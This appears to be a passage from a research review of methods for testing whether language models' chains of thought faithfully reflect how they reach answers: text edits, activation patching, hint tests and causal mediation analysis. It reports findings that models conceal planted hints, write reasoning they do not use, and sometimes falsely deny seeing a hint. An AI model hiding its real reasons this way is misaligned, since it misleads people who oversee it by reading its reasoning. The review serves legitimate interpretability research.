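Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Fluency?* with ten chains per question, three models and five benchmarks. They shuffled the sentences of each chain, calculated three measures of confidence and recorded whether the chain selected by each measure had originally given the correct answer. In another test, they left the text unchanged but calculated the confidence of each step without access to the earlier ones. They report that such disruptions lowered accuracy by less than 1% on average and conclude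 that confidence mainly reflects how fluent the text is.

The exact effect is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One gives Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 36.4% on school mathematics problems, while the more detailed results in the appendix give about 96%. In the appendix, shuffling lowered average scores across benchmarks and measures by 0.3 points for Qwen, 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.3 points for Phi-3.5-mini.

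Confidence can depend on the order of the steps even if shuffling them barely changes accuracy, because the system selects a chain based only on how the chains rank. Suppose three chains have average log-probabilities of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, and shuffling lowers them to −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1. Confidence has fallen sharply in every chain, but the system still selects the same one. Testers should therefore report the change in each chain's confidence as well as the accuracy of the selection.

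Selection by confidence may also add little accuracy even before the steps are shuffled. On GPQA-Diamond, Phi's chains were right 23.9% of the time on average, while those selected by confidence were right about 29% of the time, according to the appendix. Shuffling reduced this to about 27%, a loss of only 2 points but roughly a third of the gain from selection.

Kim and Kim propose a measure that takes the usual confidence and subtracts half the confidence calculated without the links between steps. The result should depend more on how the steps fit together. They report that the measure selects better answers, but in their comparison with one standard measure, its accuracy is slightly lower on all five benchmarks when the chains are intact. It may still be useful for detecting broken links, but these results don't establish that it selects better reasoning.

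## Comparing text edits with hint tests and interventions inside the model

Corrupting or reordering a chain of thought changes the text that a model reads. Researchers also plant a cue in the question and check whether the chain mentions it, or leave the text alone and change the model's internal values. These tests often disagree about the same model, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property. In one study of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, the answer followed a written step in 88% of cases when the researchers edited the text and in 77% when they changed internal values. The same model scored zero in another study.

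### How activation patching works

As a transformer processes a text, it computes a list of numbers for every token at every layer. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on one text and records the numbers for one token at one layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second text, replaces the numbers at the matching place with the recorded ones, and lets the model finish. Because nothing else changed, any difference from the model's normal answer to the second text comes from the copied numbers.

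Suppose a model reads "The guard arrested the thief", and a researcher replaces its internal values for "thief" with those for "smuggler" from "The guard arrested the smuggler". If the model now answers "the smuggler", the values at that position influenced its answer. If it still answers "the thief", the position may not matter, or later tokens may have received information about "thief" at a layer before the patch.

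### A lookup task with a known answer for every step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave models lists of facts about invented names, which no model could know from training. A short list might look like this:

- The keeper of Dax is Grunkum.
- The maker of Grunkum is Wole.
- The maker of Tib is Fenn.

When the model is asked for the maker of the keeper of Dax, it writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Wole", then answers Wole. For each step, the researchers wrote a prompt with one fact changed. For example, if the changed prompt says the keeper of Dax is Tib, step 1 becomes Tib and the answer becomes Fenn. The original prompt also gives Tib's maker, so a model that took step 1 to be Tib could still work out Fenn.

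They then patched each step as follows.

1. They ran the model on the changed prompt and recorded its internal values at the tokens where it wrote "Tib".
2. They went back to the original prompt and the original chain, up to the end of "Step 1: Grunkum".
3. At one layer, they replaced the values at the tokens of "Grunkum" with the recorded ones.
4. They let the model write the rest and checked whether it answered Fenn.

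For comparison, they edited the text of the same steps. They replaced "Grunkum" with "Tib", deleted what followed and let the model continue. The questions took two to six steps. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, which answered 224 of 250 questions correctly and in the proper format.

| Change | Answers that switched to the target |
| --- | --- |
| Edit the step in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
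| Patch the written step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The gap between 76.9% and 11.3% is strong evidence that the written steps influenced the answers.

### Whether text edits overstate faithfulness

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness, by 11.4 points on the 851 steps they tested with both a text edit and a patch inside the model. The two tests agreed on about 85% of these steps. The answer switched to the target under both tests for about 640 steps, only after the text edit for 111, and only after the patch for 14.

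They point out that the model can see an edited step and may follow it even if its original answer didn't depend on that step. This could explain some of the 111 cases. But a model also reads its own chain in an ordinary run. Editing a step shows what the model does with the text at that point, which is close to what people mean when they say the answer depended on the step.

The patch may also have missed real dependence. Later tokens can use information from the step at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves "Grunkum" in place at the layers below. In the paper's other results, patching had no effect from layer 20 onwards, presumably because the information had already reached later tokens. A tester who tried only layer 20 would have concluded that the steps didn't matter. Some patches also transferred only part of a name, because the two names had different numbers of tokens.

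The control that patched the underlying fact supports this criticism. The model needs that fact to find the answer, so a perfect test should detect the dependence almost every time, yet patching switched only 83% of answers. If patching misses 17% of cases where the dependence is nearly certain, it could easily miss another 11% that text editing finds. (The comparison is imperfect, because after a change to the fact the model has to write the whole chain again.)

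A tester could check this by patching the step at all layers at once. Later tokens would get almost no information about "Grunkum" from those positions, making the patch nearly equivalent to the text edit. If the rate rose towards 88%, the limits of patching one layer would explain most of the original gap. Until someone runs this test, the 77% is better read as a lower estimate of dependence than as the true value.

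The gap was 20.2 points on two-step questions and 6.6 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore warn that text edits mislead most on easy questions, where reasoning looks most fluent. The gap may instead be larger on easy questions because the model can also find the answer directly from the facts, and a partial patch is too weak to override that.

They also tested the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The share of patches that switched its answer to the target fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. They describe the smaller model's reasoning as degrading into narration on harder questions. However, after a change to the first of six steps, a model has to get five more lookups right to reach the target, so a weak model might follow the changed step and then make a mistake. The smaller model's score after text edits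 was only 9 to 19 points higher than its score after patches across the range, so the text-edit score must have fallen too. The fall after patches would be better evidence of narration if most of the answers that missed the target had stayed the same, but the paper doesn't report how many did for each number of steps.

### Why another patching test gives the same model a zero

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched in the opposite direction. They took a prompt that contained reasoning and replaced the values at the reasoning tokens with values from a prompt without it. They then measured how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell, and did the same for random tokens outside the reasoning. Apart from a rule that sets very small effects to zero, their index at each layer is

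index = max(0, reasoning effect − control effect) / (reasoning effect + control effect).

The score runs from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-4B averaged 0.0000 across its 36 layers. In such cases, called "bypass regimes", the model may write plausible reasoning without relying on it.

The score doesn't contradict the 77%, because the experiment differed in almost every respect. It used 20 yes-or-no questions, and the "reasoning" consisted of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, not steps the model had written. The formula also subtracts the control. If replacing the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 2 and replacing random tokens lowers it by 2.5, the index is 0, although the reasoning clearly had an effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a late patch can miss information that has already moved to other positions.

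Their measure also has no target, so a change in the score for one answer can't show what the model followed instead. The experiments on position codes in video models have the same limitation.

### Information that is present but may not be used

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied hidden-state values from a chain of thought and patched them into a run where the model had to answer at once. Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.7% of school mathematics problems without a chain and 84.6% with one. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including many where the chain itself had ended in a wrong answer.

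In the 99.5% figure, a problem counts as solved if any patch works. With chains of about 180 tokens and patches at every second layer, that is nearly 3,000 attempts per problem. Similarly, RoBERTa correctly labelled at least one of 100 shuffles for almost every sentence pair. Individual patches succeeded much less often. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), a follow-up on 25 tasks, found average success rates of 17% for Llama and 28% for a Qwen model.

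A successful patch doesn't necessarily contain the answer. Patching often made the model write out its reasoning, although the prompt had told it not to. When this led to a full written solution, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only a number. Random values of the same size, which can't encode a solution, still worked in 20.7% of the cases where a real patch had succeeded. The experiments show that a chain's internal values often contain something that helps to solve the problem, but they don't show that the model used it in the original run.

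In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a concept's presence inside a model predicts whether the model uses it. They used sparse autoencoders to list the concepts that were active when a model answered immediately and when it answered after a chain of thought. They then removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Removing them usually had a much larger effect than removing random concepts. But among cases with above-median overlap between the two lists, only 54% had an above-median effect, where chance would give 50%. The amount of overlap therefore predicts very little about how much the shared concepts affect the answer.

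Wang and colleagues also found that concepts with a large effect didn't always appear in the written chain. When they removed the shared concepts from the run with a chain instead, the answer's probability fell by a similarly large amount. But they made both changes at the point where the model gives its answer, so the results can't show whether the concepts came from the chain's text or directly from the question.

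### Editing a checklist instead of a chain

The results of text edits also vary by task. In *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote a structured intermediate result before their answer, such as a checklist for grading a chemistry exam. Fixed rules turn each checklist into a score, so every edit implies exactly one new answer. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

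| Task | Answer matches the model's own intermediate result | Answer matches the edited one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 48% |
| Predicting what a program outputs | 46% | 30% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise a larger gap, of about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, but they get it by comparing the first column with the share of cases in which both answers matched. That share can't exceed the first column, and occasional mistakes by the models will make it lower. In the separate columns, the drop for chemistry is only 5 or 6 points, and for tables the models followed the edited version more often than their own.

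When models could pass the intermediate result to a tool that calculated the answer, most of the gap disappeared. Many of the failures therefore occurred because the models had trouble working out the answer, which a tester could mistake for ignoring the checklist.

The program task has a different problem, because the program was still in the prompt and a capable model could run through it again and get the original output. The largest model (235 billion parameters) gave answers that matched its own trace of the program 74% of the time and the edited trace only 17%. Ignoring the edit may be good reasoning, as it may be when models bypass false steps in arithmetic. Qwen3-4B followed 22% of edits to program traces but 88.2% of edits in the lookup task. The lookup prompt also contained the right answer, but the edited step led to another answer that the model could look up.

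### Hint tests

In a hint test, the researcher plants an influence on the model's answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" and asks again. If the model switches to C and its chain of thought never mentions the professor, it has probably left out a cause of the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that cues such as a suggested answer swayed models whose chains of thought didn't mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young tested 12 open-weight models with the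 same kinds of hint and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues considerably more often than other models do.

These rates depend on what counts as the explanation and who judges it. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

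The judge also has to decide whether a passing mention of the hint counts as acknowledging it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), an automatic pipeline counted 883 chains as acknowledging a user's or expert's suggestion when Claude Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened only twice. Nearly all the disagreement was about whether the chain presented the hint as something the answer depended on.

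A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that a model first got wrong and then got right after a hint. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Their hints pointed to the correct answer, which makes chance switches more likely, but any hint test should include several runs without the hint.

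### Chains that fail a hint test and pass others

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful. They ran hint tests on three small models and three sets of questions, and at least 80% of the chains failed in every setting. They then ran two other tests on the chains that failed.

In the first test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failing chains in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. In the second test, they trained the model to forget one written step at a time and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way had a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The second test is lenient because a chain passes if even one step influences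 the answer.

They also sampled each question many times, since a chain might omit the hint only because it is a short summary. For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 13% per attempt would be enough to reach that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who reads a single chain would therefore still usually see no mention of the hint. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning the hint.

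Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of the hint's effect that passes through the chain of thought from the part that doesn't. The researcher pairs the hinted question with a chain written without the hint, or the unhinted question with a chain written with it. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Question | Chain | Probability of the hinted answer |
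| --- | --- | --- |
| without the hint | written without the hint | 10% |
| with the hint | written without the hint | 30% |
| without the hint | written with the hint | 45% |

The direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points, and the indirect effect, which passes through the chain, is 45 − 10 = 35 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets.

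These results show that a chain can influence the answer without revealing why the model wrote it. A model that has seen the professor's opinion may write an argument for C, and that argument then makes C more likely. Because the answer depends on the chain, the chain should pass a test that corrupts it, but it would still mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose C. I think Zaman and Srivastava are right that hint tests don't show that a chain has no effect on the answer, but leaving out the hint still matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

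In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) defend a stricter standard with three requirements, which they define in terms of the prompt (P), the chain (C) and the answer (A).

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
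- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

On this view, the chain is incomplete if a hint changes the answer while leaving the chain nearly the same, because the hint bypasses the chain. This is consistent with the direct effect. But if a hint affects the answer only through the argument in the chain, the prompt adds nothing once the chain is known, so the chain counts as complete even without mentioning the hint. The formal standard therefore doesn't always agree with a hint test either.

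A false denial is harder to excuse as an incomplete summary than an omission is. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they had not seen one.

### Checking the tests themselves

To find out which test is right, researchers need cases where they already know the model's reason. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by changing facts a model has learned. One version learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first version, a good test should score the explanation "because Berlin is the capital" as more faithful than "because London is the capital".

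Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures, including four based on corrupting reasoning chains, and all of them often failed to beat random guessing. In the main experiments, they changed the models' beliefs through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. Their results are a reason to distrust scores for single explanations, but may not show how the measures perform on reasoning that a model wrote.

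Angdembay and colleagues instead compared the tests with human judgments of about 1,300 chains in FaithCoT-Bench. One measure deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(answer | chain) − P(answer | chain without step i)|,

where T is the number of steps. A faithful chain should score higher. But when the researchers took one chain that people had called faithful and one that they had called unfaithful, the faithful chain had the higher score only 35% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while one that is justifying a given answer depends more on its exact text. The measure then detects how tightly the answer is tied to the chain, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

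The human labels aren't a reliable standard either, given Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human opinion. In this benchmark, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer, which may have influenced the annotators.

Jia and colleagues compared their measures with how often models acknowledged hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged them in 89.4% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen to score as more faithful. But one measure of necessity, which blocks the answer from drawing on the chain of thought and records how much the answer's probabilities shift, ranked the DeepSeek model higher. The researchers treat this as a fault in the measure. Qwen might also mention hints more often while its answers depend less on its chain of thought, and a comparison of two models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

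We should therefore expect some disagreement between tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it for the task, which fits the high scores on long lookups. The table lists what each test can detect when it works as intended, and what it can miss.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle or reverse the input | Sensitivity of the answer to the arrangement | Use of the arrangement when the content alone is enough |
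| Corrupt a step and let the model continue | An answer that follows the step's content | A step that the model used but can work out again |
| Corrupt a step and read the answer at once, as NLDD does | Immediate loss of support for the answer | Recovery through further reasoning |
| Reorder the steps of a finished chain | Need for the order when reading the chain | Need for the order when writing it |
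| Patch a written step, with a known target | Influence of the step's internal values at one layer | Information that later tokens take from other layers |
| Patch values from a chain into a direct answer | Information that could help to solve the problem | Whether the model used that information originally |
| Remove concepts shared by both runs | Dependence of the answer on those concepts | Whether the concepts came from the chain's text |
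| Plant a hint | A known influence that the chain leaves out | Influences that nobody planted, and whether the stated steps mattered |
| Causal mediation analysis | The share of a hint's effect that passes through the chain | Whether a reader could tell that the hint was involved |
| Ask people or another model to judge the chain | Visible gaps and contradictions | A convincing account that played no part in the answer |
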